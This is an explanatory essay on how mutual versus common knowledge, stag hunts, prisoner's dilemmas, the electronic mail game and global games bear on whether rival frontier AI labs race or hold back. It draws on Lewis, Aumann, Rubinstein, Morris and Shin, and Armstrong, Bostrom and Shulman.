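# Common knowledge, mutual knowledge and the race to build frontier AI

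## Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and races

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is much weaker. It requires only that everyone knows the fact, not that anyone knows the others know it. The difference matters for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because each company's speed depends partly on what its leaders believe about their rivals and what they think those rivals believe about them.

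Suppose two such companies, lab A and lab B, have equally capable best models. An outside evaluator phones the head of each lab to say so, and neither head knows about the other's call. Both now know that the models are equally capable, but the head of lab A may still think that her rival is about to cut corners because he believes he is behind. He may think the same of her. The evaluator then brings both heads into one room and reads out the same result. They learn nothing new about the models, but each learns that the other knows the result. Because each watched the other listen, each also knows that the other knows this, and so on. If either lab then rushes, the other can no longer explain it by supposing that its rival hasn't heard the result.

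OpenAI and Anthropic once did something close to this. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety evaluations on each other's models over the summer of 2025 and blogged about them on the same day in August. They tested only publicly available models, looking for made-up facts and misalignment (a model not doing what its builders want). So the tests did not show which company was ahead, least of all in unreleased models.

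### Levels of knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a more everyday example. Every student comes to class knowing that Peter, the instructor, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says aloud that Peter will be late again, their mutual knowledge becomes common knowledge.

A fact is second-order mutual knowledge when everyone knows that everyone knows it, and third-order when everyone knows that it is second-order. Common knowledge requires every finite order. A puzzle about messy diners shows that people can act on third-order knowledge. Several people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the others' faces but not her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces.

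Suppose two diners are messy. Each sees the other, so both knew before the announcement that someone was messy. But each thought her own face might be clean, in which case the other would have seen no sauce. After the announcement, a lone messy diner would wipe her face at the first ring. Nobody does, so each of the two infers that her own face is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With three messy diners it takes three rings, even though everyone knew from the start that everyone knew someone was messy. Without the cook's announcement, no diner could work out that she was messy, however many times the bell rang.

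The cook's announcement is a public event, meaning that everyone involved witnesses it and sees the others witness it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes the two-person case as both people being present when the event happens and seeing each other there. The economist Paul Milgrom formally defined a public event as one that cannot occur without everyone knowing it. Private briefings do not create a public event, no matter how many people receive them.

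### Lewis's account and Aumann's

Nobody can think through infinitely many levels. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term, had an answer to this. In the definition that Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, gave, common knowledge rests on some state of affairs that meets three conditions. In the labs' case the state of affairs is the evaluator's reading the result aloud to both heads:

1. Both have reason to believe that the reading took place.
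2. The reading indicates to both that both have reason to believe it took place.
3. The reading indicates to both that the models are level.

The first and third conditions give each head reason to believe that the models are level. If each also has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, then each has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe this, and the same step can be repeated indefinitely. The three conditions therefore generate the whole chain. Nobody has to hold it in mind, because it consists of reasons to believe rather than actual beliefs.

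Lewis's account depends heavily on the added premise. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, points out that Lewis never derived it from his definitions, so it has to be an axiom. It is also the part of the account most likely to fail between rival labs. If the head of lab B suspects that the head of lab A thinks the evaluator is incompetent, the chain breaks at the second level, even though both heard every word. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing in his account guarantees that the belief is true, so two labs can have common knowledge, in his sense, of a wrong test result.

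Robert Aumann, a mathematician working in game theory, put the idea in terms of what each party can tell apart. List the possible states of the world. Each party's information divides the list into cells, and the party knows which cell contains the true state but not which state within the cell is true. Aumann's paper has an example with four equally likely states and no story attached. With a story about the labs it looks like this:

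| State | Who is ahead | Does lab A have the test result? | Are the models dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Level | Yes | No |
| 3 | Level | No | No |
| 4 | Lab B | No | Yes |

Lab A knows only whether it has the result and, if so, what it is. Its cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Lab B always has the result but cannot see whether lab A does, so its cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

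Suppose the true state is 1. Lab A considers states 1 and 2 possible, and lab B considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible. The labs' models are level in all three states, so both labs know the models are level, and this fact is mutual knowledge. But lab B cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 lab A could not rule out state 4, where lab B is ahead. So lab B does not know that lab A knows the models are level.

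Aumann's test for common knowledge is to merge overlapping cells, whichever lab they belong to, until none overlap. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout the merged block that contains the true state. Here {1, 2} overlaps {1, 2, 3}, which overlaps {3, 4}, so all four states merge into one block. The models aren't level in state 4, so the tie isn't common knowledge. When the evaluator publicly announces that the models are level, both labs rule out state 4. The block shrinks to {1, 2, 3}, and the tie becomes common knowledge.

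In the same table, before the announcement, lab A puts the chance that the models are dangerous at 1/2 and lab B puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, because lab A can work out that lab B is at 1/3, and lab B can work out that lab A is at 1/2 whichever cell lab A is in. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge, their current probabilities must be equal. He used these numbers to show that mutual knowledge is not enough for his theorem, since two people can know each other's probabilities and still differ.

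After the announcement, lab B knows less about lab A's view of the danger than it did before. The announcement rules out state 4, so in state 3 lab A would now be certain that the models are safe. Lab B therefore cannot tell whether lab A's figure is 1/2 or 0. If lab A then states that its figure is 1/2, lab B rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. The labs needed two announcements, one about capability and one about danger.

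Real labs may start from different priors, in which case the theorem does not apply. Exact common knowledge is also hard to achieve outside a shared room, so theorists also study common p-belief, a probabilistic version, and puzzles such as the electronic mail game, where messages may get lost.

### Two games

Whether any of this changes what a lab does depends on the game it is in. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only their own choice. In the tables below, each lab either holds back or races, and the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff. "Racing" means developing as fast as possible, with less care for safety than a lab would take without a rival.

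In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In the only equilibrium, both race, although both would prefer the top left cell. In a single play of this game, A's beliefs about B's intentions, or about B's beliefs, make no difference, because A does better by racing whatever B does.

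The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay with the hunt, but each of them can catch a rabbit alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. The two equilibria in which each lab makes a definite choice are joint restraint and joint racing, and both labs prefer joint restraint. Lewis used the same hunt in *Convention* and noted that the bad outcome sustains itself just as the good one does, because nobody has a reason to go after the stag alone. With these payoffs, lab A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. B makes the same calculation about A. Common knowledge can therefore matter, because each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to expect.

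Commentators disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it the classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. But that description fits the stag hunt equally well. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt. Commentators disagree about what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped, and a lab's complaint that it cannot stop alone does not settle this.

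*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a way to decide which game the race is. Let W be the gain from winning with an AI that does what its builder wants, D the loss if the AI escapes control, and p the probability of that loss. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Racing against a rival who holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). Below that threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%; if the two are equal in size, it is 50%. One reader objected that for an individual leader, who might hope to escape ageing and death, the prize could be as large as the loss. The objection is fair, and it means that two labs with the same evidence may face different payoffs.

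The essay's model has a single choice, whether to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously and finds a similar pattern. Among equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race, only racing is possible when the hazard is low, and only pacing (slowing so that safety work can keep up) is possible when it is high. Both are possible at intermediate hazards, where expectations about the rival matter most.

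### Capability, danger and restraint

A lab has at least three things to find out about a rival: how capable its models are, how dangerous its leaders think those models are, and whether it is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh model the corresponding quantities separately. Each firm has a capability level, a hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and each firm chooses a speed between zero and full. Unlike actual labs, both firms in their main model see the capabilities and know how the hazard works, so they never disagree about the danger.

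Equal scores don't show how fast labs are moving, since two labs with equal models may both be racing at full speed or may both have slowed down last month. Public warnings about danger don't show this either. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him in an account of executives who thought they could not safely slow the race on their own. Rivals could read about each other's fears and still not know whether anyone had slowed down. According to a July report in Fortune (2026), the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

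Others can also learn that a lab is showing restraint without learning how capable its models are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes publishing every lab's capability findings from monitoring how much computing power each lab uses for safety, because monitoring lets labs keep their findings private. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that labs disclose their governance arrangements. This would not reveal how capable a model is or, by itself, whether its developer has slowed down.

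Who learns these things matters as much as what they are. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete directly. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, are rivals too, but they can also set rules for the developers on their territory, so what a government knows may matter even when rival labs do not know it. Outside evaluators do not compete in the race, and they can make private findings partly public. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. Rival developers and governments can read METR's conclusions and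 know that others have read them, but they cannot check the unpublished evidence.

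## Why doubt about a rival's beliefs can cause a race

Higher-order beliefs (beliefs about another party's beliefs) can change what a lab does only if the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a published test result could change how valuable the labs think racing is, but this effect would not depend on their beliefs about each other. People who have modelled the race disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma.

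### Is racing always best?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less care for safety. One country is certain to get there first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

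Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so that the gain is 24. With c at 10, both countries accelerate. With c at 40, each country's payoffs are these:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
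|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | −4 |
| **Accelerated** | 44 | 20 |

Staying at baseline now gains 16 if the rival does the same and loses 24 if it doesn't, so a country should stay at baseline only if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to do so. The required confidence is 24 divided by c, which is 96% when c is 25 and 24% when c is 100. Greater danger first turns the dilemma into a coordination game, then lowers how confident a country must be in its rival to stay at baseline.

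Despite its title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a model similar to that of Abraham and colleagues, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma when disaster is unlikely and a stag hunt when it is likely. The models differ more in what happens if both countries hold back. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, someone still wins, so each country has to worry about the size of the prize it may be handing over. This fits an agreement to slow down better than an agreement to stop. The essay's model is a better fit for an agreement to stop, because nobody builds anything if both hold back.

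*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that how bad losing would be has no effect on which game the labs are playing, because a lab deciding whether to race against a rival that has stopped is in no danger of losing to it. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, because a side that secretly builds a controllable system first has won.

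This is right but incomplete, because the fear of losing still affects how sure a lab must be that its rival has stopped. Take the essay's case in which disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and put the chance of disaster at 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a lab should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62%. Ash's worry therefore makes it harder for labs in a stag hunt to cooperate, though it does not turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

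The essay also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Under the essay's nine-to-one assumption, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a stag hunt at 10%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a lab that puts the chance at 10% would need to be certain that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At 15%, it would need to be 63% sure. So even people who accept that the game is a stag hunt may put the risk at a level where modest doubts about a rival are enough to start a race.

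Neither model includes such doubts. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks the same way, and leave private information for later work. They still conclude that the United States and China could cooperate only if they had ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. That conclusion is plausible, but it needs an argument about what happens when common knowledge is missing.

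### Messages that may not arrive

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are in. The same setup applies easily to two labs, and the numbers used here are made up.

In a hypothetical race between two labs, A and B, there is a 40% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. A lab that races always gets a payoff of 0. If the models are dangerous, each lab gets 2 if both hold back, but a lab that holds back alone gets −3. If the models are safe, a lab that holds back gets −3 whatever its rival does, so both labs race. Only lab A can test whether the models are dangerous. If the test finds danger, A's computer sends B a warning. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost,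 and the exchange ends when one is.

| What happens | Probability | What the labs know |
|---|---|---|
| The models are safe and A sends nothing | 0.6 | Only A knows they are safe |
| A's warning goes missing | 0.04 | Only A knows of the danger |
| The warning arrives but B's confirmation goes missing | 0.036 | Both know, but A doesn't know that B knows |
| B's confirmation arrives but A's reply goes missing | 0.0324 | A also knows that B knows, but B doesn't know this |

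The table continues without end, and each row is nine-tenths as likely as the one above. If the danger were common knowledge, the labs would be in a stag hunt and could both hold back, but they never do when they have to rely on the messages.

If lab B has received no warning, either the models are safe (prior probability 0.6) or they are dangerous and the warning was lost (0.04), so B thinks the models are 94% likely to be safe. Even if B were sure that A holds back whenever there is danger, B would expect to lose about 2.7 by holding back, so it races.

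Suppose lab A has sent the warning and heard nothing. Either the warning was lost, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A therefore puts the probability that the warning was lost at 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. B races if the warning was lost, so the probability that B holds back is at most 0.47. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff from holding back is 2q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 0.6. Since q is at most 0.47, A races.

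Lab B has received the warning, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. By the same calculation, it puts the probability that its confirmation was lost at 0.53. If it was lost, A is in the position just described and races, so B races too. The same reasoning applies after each further message, however many are sent. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows in general that if players take the safe option after any smaller number of messages, a player who has reached the next number should take it too.

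More reliable equipment does not help. If a lab sends a message and gets no reply, either its message or the reply was lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, give the chance that the lab's message was lost as 1/(2 − ε), where ε is the chance that any one message is lost. That is above one half however small ε is, because the reply could be lost only if the lab's message had arrived.

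Reducing the loss from holding back alone does help. If that loss were 1 instead of 3, lab A would need to think B only one-third likely to hold back, so a probability of 0.47 would be enough. Both labs could then hold back from the first warning. The unravelling occurs only if the loss from lone restraint is nearly as large as the gain from joint restraint, or larger.

A government that can enforce a binding rule could also obtain restraint, without giving the labs common knowledge of the danger. Morris and Shin, who tell the story with two generals who must attack together, distinguish generals who follow orders from generals who act in their own interest. Suppose a law required lab A to hold back whenever its test found danger, and B to hold back whenever it received the warning. The labs would then hold back together in 90% of the dangerous cases, and each would expect to do better than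 by racing. Without the law, the rule fails because A would rather break it when it has heard nothing back, and B can predict this.

### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Many levels of knowledge are a poor substitute for common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) studies a better one, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This allows the same small doubt at every level, where common knowledge requires certainty.

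In the game above, a lab holds back only if it gives a probability of at least 0.6 to the models being dangerous and the other lab holding back too. So when both hold back, each gives at least 0.6 to a situation in which the other also gives it at least 0.6, which makes the danger common 0.6-belief. But if lab A has sent its warning and heard nothing back, it gives only 0.47 to lab B having heard of the danger. Later messages remove this doubt, but B may wonder whether A still has it, and A may wonder whether B is wondering. The danger therefore never becomes common p-belief for any p above 0.47, which is short of the 0.6 needed for both labs to hold back.

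In a version without confirmations, Lab A sends one warning and B cannot reply. A is 90% sure that B received it, and if B did, B knows that A sent it. So when the warning arrives, the danger is common 0.9-belief. B can hold back when it receives the warning, and A can hold back after sending it, with an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Monderer and Samet proved a result of this kind for the version without replies.

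The labs can therefore hold back after one warning that allows no reply, but not after seventeen confirmations, even though the confirmations give them far more knowledge of each other's knowledge. Silence is evidence that a message was lost only when a reply is due. This is a reason for rival labs to prefer one announcement, through a channel that each expects the other to follow, to a private exchange of assurances with no natural last message.

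Morris and Shin state the general result for games with finitely many players and actions. If players can coordinate when the game is common knowledge, they can nearly always coordinate when it is common p-belief, for some p close enough to one. Players acting in their own interest also need common p-belief to coordinate.

Common p-belief is no longer enough when the players choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin consider players who each want to match the others, when the best choice to match on depends on the circumstances. If the circumstances are common knowledge, the players can always match on the best choice. If there is only common p-belief about them, however close p is to one, the only equilibrium is a fixed convention that ignores the circumstances. Labs that wanted above all to match each other's speed might therefore manage a fixed speed limit, but not one that tightened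 as the danger grew.

### More than two labs

When there are several labs, who has talked to whom can matter more than how much they have talked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the economist Michael Chwe in which people join a revolt only if enough others do. The model can be adapted to four labs, each willing to hold back if at least three of the four do. The only way for a lab to learn whether another is willing is to talk to it.

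In the first case, the labs talk in a square: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. Lab 1 knows that three labs are willing to hold back: itself, lab 2 and lab 4. But it has not talked to lab 3, which might never hold back. If so, lab 2, which has not talked to lab 4, could count on only itself and lab 1, and would race. Lab 1 therefore can't rely on lab 2 to hold back, so it races. The other three labs reason in the same way, and all four race even though each knows that three labs are willing to hold back.

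If labs 1, 2 and 3 all talk to one another and lab 4 talks only to lab 3, there are still four conversations. But the first three labs now have common knowledge that all three are willing, so they can hold back whatever lab 4 does. Chwe's model separates mutual from common knowledge unusually clearly, but it assumes that when both outcomes are possible, people reach the one with the most participation.

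*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together, and to messages with more realistic timing. A series of one-on-one meetings between chief executives may therefore achieve less than one meeting they all attend.

### Private readings of the danger

So far we have assumed that one lab knows the facts exactly. More realistically, each lab has its own slightly inaccurate estimate. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such games, which economists call global games, in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied them to currency crises, in which each speculator's best move depends on what the others do.

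Suppose each lab's payoff is v if both show restraint, v − 5 if it alone does, and 0 if it races. The greater the danger, the higher v is, because there is more to gain by avoiding it. Racing is dominant if v is below 0, and restraint is dominant if v is above 5, since even lone restraint then beats racing. If v is between 0 and 5, the labs are in a stag hunt.

Each lab now gets a private reading of v with a small random error. Suppose v could initially have been anything over a wide range, so each lab thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be above or below its own. A lab with a clearly negative reading races. A lab with a reading just above 0 thinks it about 50% likely that its rival has a lower reading and will race. Restraint would then bring an average loss of 2.5 and almost no gain, so this lab races too. That gives a lab with a slightly higher reading reason to race, and so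 on up to 2.5, where the gain from restraint equals the expected loss. The same reasoning works downwards from 5, because a lab with a reading just under 5 thinks it about 50% likely that its rival will hold back whatever happens. Labs therefore race on readings below 2.5 and hold back on readings above it.

| Value of v | If both see v publicly | If each has a private reading |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Both race | Both race |
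| 0 to 2.5 | Both race or both hold back | Both race |
| 2.5 to 5 | Both race or both hold back | Both hold back |
| Above 5 | Both hold back | Both hold back |

Between 0 and 2.5, the labs race even though both would gain from joint restraint and both know it. Suppose readings are never off by more than 0.1 and both labs read exactly 2. Each lab then knows that v is at least 1.9. It also knows that the other's reading is at least 1.8, so the other must know that v is at least 1.7. Each further level of knowledge lowers this bound by another 0.2. The labs therefore have tenth-order mutual knowledge that joint restraint is worth something, but not eleventh-order. Suspecting that a rival with a slightly lower reading might race is enough to make a lab race, even if it never works through these levels.

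A public reading is common knowledge, which removes the suspicion, so the labs can hold back at any v above 0. But they can also race at any v below 5, because each may expect the other to. Publication is therefore risky when v is between 2.5 and 5, where the labs were sure to hold back with private readings. When both outcomes are possible, which one follows depends on what the labs expect of each other for other reasons, such as precedent or an earlier agreement.

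Real labs would have both public and private evidence, such as published test scores and their own estimates of a rival's unreleased models. Morris and Shin found in their survey *Global Games* (2003) that the model still makes a single prediction if the private evidence is precise enough compared with the public evidence. Labs may therefore still act on their private estimates after a vague result is published.

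### A small chance of a hostile rival

A lab may also be unsure what its rival wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. For nearly all countries the best outcome is that neither arms, but there is a small chance that a country would arm whatever the other did.

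Suppose that arming costs a country anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. Arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 5, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 110. A country with a cost below 5 arms whatever its rival does, so there is a 5% chance that the rival is hostile in this way. The other 95% of countries would stay unarmed if they were sure that their rivals would too.

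A country with a cost of 10 has at least a 5% chance of facing an armed rival, so arming is worth at least 0.05 × 110 + 0.95 × 5 = 10.25, and it arms. The same is true of every country with a cost below 10.25, so the chance of an armed rival is at least 10.25%, and arming is worth at least 15.8. The value passes 100 at the fourteenth step of this reasoning, so both countries arm with certainty, even when each would have been content not to arm.

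The fear spreads because there is always another country slightly less willing to arm than those already frightened into it. If the 95% all had a cost of 60, the first step would persuade none of them to arm, and they could hold back. So the size of the hostile minority matters less than whether enough countries are wavering for the fear to spread.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the countries talk first, although talking uses no resources and commits neither country to anything. If the chance of a hostile type is small enough, there is still an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The fairly tough countries, those in the middle of the chain, identify themselves by what they say. This breaks the chain, because the remaining countries no longer have to fear them when both sides have sounded peaceful. The truly hostile countries also sound peaceful but then arm, which is why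 there must be few of them. There is also always an equilibrium in which both countries ignore the talk.

Each lab is uncertain about its rivals' motives, so an evaluation that revealed every lab's capabilities would not remove the uncertainty. A lab that knew its rival's AI model in detail could still fear that if it stopped racing, the rival would race anyway.

### When a public signal counts for too much

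Players who want to act alike also give public information more weight than its precision alone would justify. In the model in *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), many people each receive a private signal and a shared public signal about some quantity. Each person wants to choose a number close to the truth and close to what the others choose. If the two signals are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth gives them equal weight. Someone who cares equally about both aims puts two-thirds of the weight on the public signal in equilibrium, because it also helps predict what everyone else will do.

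A lab that wants to match its rivals' pace has reason to rely on a published test score, even when its own estimate is just as good, because its rivals can see the score too. If the score is wrong, every lab makes the same mistake. A score that overstates how fast one company is moving could lead all the others to speed up, including some whose staff doubt the score but expect other labs to react to it.

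Morris and Shin showed that more precise public information can leave people worse off. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this happens in their model only if private signals are at least eight times as precise as the public one. Labs probably don't have private information that good about each other's unreleased models. In their model, society also gains nothing when people make the same choice, whereas in a stag hunt both labs would benefit from joint restraint. The overweighting of public information is therefore a better reason to make published results accurate than to keep them secret.

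### Does anyone ever have common knowledge?

Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Harvey Lederman that resembles the one about private readings. In it, Alice and Bob look at a toy boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. Sight is imprecise, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it might look 298 cm tall to Alice. Enough of these steps reach 100 cm, so Alice and Bob lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though both can easily see that it is.

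Daniel Immerman replied that people can often rule out some of the values in between, for example if they know that all the masts between 100 and 300 cm have been stolen. Such a gap breaks the chain. His reply applies better to a pass-or-fail test result than to an estimate that could take any value.

*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve blurred vision or missing messages. A person presses buttons on an alarm clock that doesn't show whether the alarm is on. An AI assistant sees whether it is on but not which button the person pressed. The two never have common knowledge that the alarm is off, however many times in a row the person presses the off button. A rival who can observe only the results of a lab's decisions is somewhat like the assistant.

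One can also doubt that common knowledge is needed. Rubinstein himself found his result counterintuitive, since most people would surely coordinate after seventeen messages. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that long exchanges do not happen if sending messages or paying attention to them takes effort or money. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) rejects the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their own rationality. Without that assumption, rational players may coordinate after a few messages.

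Suppose each of the two labs thinks there is some chance that the other is principled, meaning that it holds back as soon as it knows of the danger, whatever it expects its rival to do. Lab B has received the warning and sent a confirmation, but has had no reply. B sees a 0.53 probability that A is still waiting for the confirmation, in which case A holds back only if it is principled. In the remaining 0.47, A has received the confirmation and may hold back even if it isn't principled. If the chance of a principled rival is 24%, the total probability that A holds back can reach the 0.6 that B needs. Joint restraint then becomes an equilibrium once the warning and the first confirmation have arrived. The possibility of a principled rival can therefore support restraint, much as a few hostile countries can start an arms race, but there is still an equilibrium in which all the labs that aren't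 principled race.

Lederman is probably right that rational people can coordinate without literal common knowledge, but public events are still useful. The games above need only common p-belief, and public events are a good way to produce it. Suppose the heads of two labs hear a test result in the same room, and each is 95% sure that the other heard and understood it. The result is then common 0.95-belief, which is more than enough when restraint needs 60% confidence. It would not be enough for a lab that thought the danger was barely large enough to stop racing from being the dominant strategy, because that lab would need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back.

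## Race models in which capabilities are hidden or public

In the games described so far, labs were unsure how dangerous their models were or what a rival intended. Evaluations and leaks, however, mostly reveal how capable a lab's models are. Several models of technology races compare what happens when racers hide their capabilities with what happens when those capabilities are public, meaning common knowledge. These race models leave out cases where rivals know each other's capabilities without knowing that the other knows.

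### Too much information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each lab has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each lab also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is c − s. The lab with the highest score builds the AI first, however small its lead. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

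A lab gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, runs from 0, for a lab that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a lab that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a lab's score, so a high µ means that capability matters more than skipping precautions.

Suppose two labs' capabilities are public and the leader's advantage is ∆. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than ∆ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the laggard gets just under s − ∆ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. These are equal when s = ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is greater than 1. The laggard would overtake if the leader chose a higher level, and a lower level would add risk without helping the leader win.

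With enmity at 0.8 and capabilities of 1.7 and 1.3, the gap is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety level below 0.1, for a payoff just under 0.1. It gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by losing, so it stays behind. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If the gap were only 0.1, the chance would be 87.5%.

When each of two labs knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to 1. A strong lab expects to be ahead and can afford precautions. A weak lab thinks it is probably behind and cuts corners. With enmity at 0.8 and µ at 2, the chances of disaster are as follows:

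| Capabilities | Each lab knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 and 1.3 | 6% | 50% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 44% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 27% | 35% |

Publishing capabilities is disastrous for the two strong labs in the first row, because the leader learns that a rival is close behind. It makes the second pair safe, because the stronger lab learns that its rival is not a threat.

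Average risk is higher with public capabilities because strong labs also cut corners if they are close in capability. With private information, the winner takes a big risk only if it is weak, and a weak lab wins only if its rival is also weak. Doubling µ makes it about a quarter as likely that both labs are weak, but only halves the chance that they are close. When µ is 10, the average risk is 1% with private information and 8% with public information. With five labs instead of two, the figures are 0.2% and 18%, because the winner is rarely weak but often has a rival close behind.

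Armstrong and colleagues also considered labs that don't even know their own capabilities. In the two-lab example, this ignorance reduces the risk to zero. Each lab thinks it has an even chance of winning, so reducing its safety from 1 to 0.99 adds 0.005 to the risk. It also raises the lab's chance of winning by 0.005, but with enmity at 0.8 that gain is worth only 0.004. The assumption fairly described AI research when the paper came out, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work, but it doesn't describe labs that regularly test their own models.

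Whether publishing capabilities is harmful depends a lot on enmity. Under the earlier assumption, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Losing is then 2 units worse than winning and disaster is 10 units worse, so enmity is only 0.2. With µ at 2, publishing capabilities would lower the average risk from 12% to 10%. If losing is instead three times as bad as winning is good, enmity is 0.4 and publishing raises the risk from 16% to 19%. So labs that fear disaster much more than losing may be safer if their capabilities are public. The paper advises sharing information when enmity and µ are both low and keeping it secret otherwise, but warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

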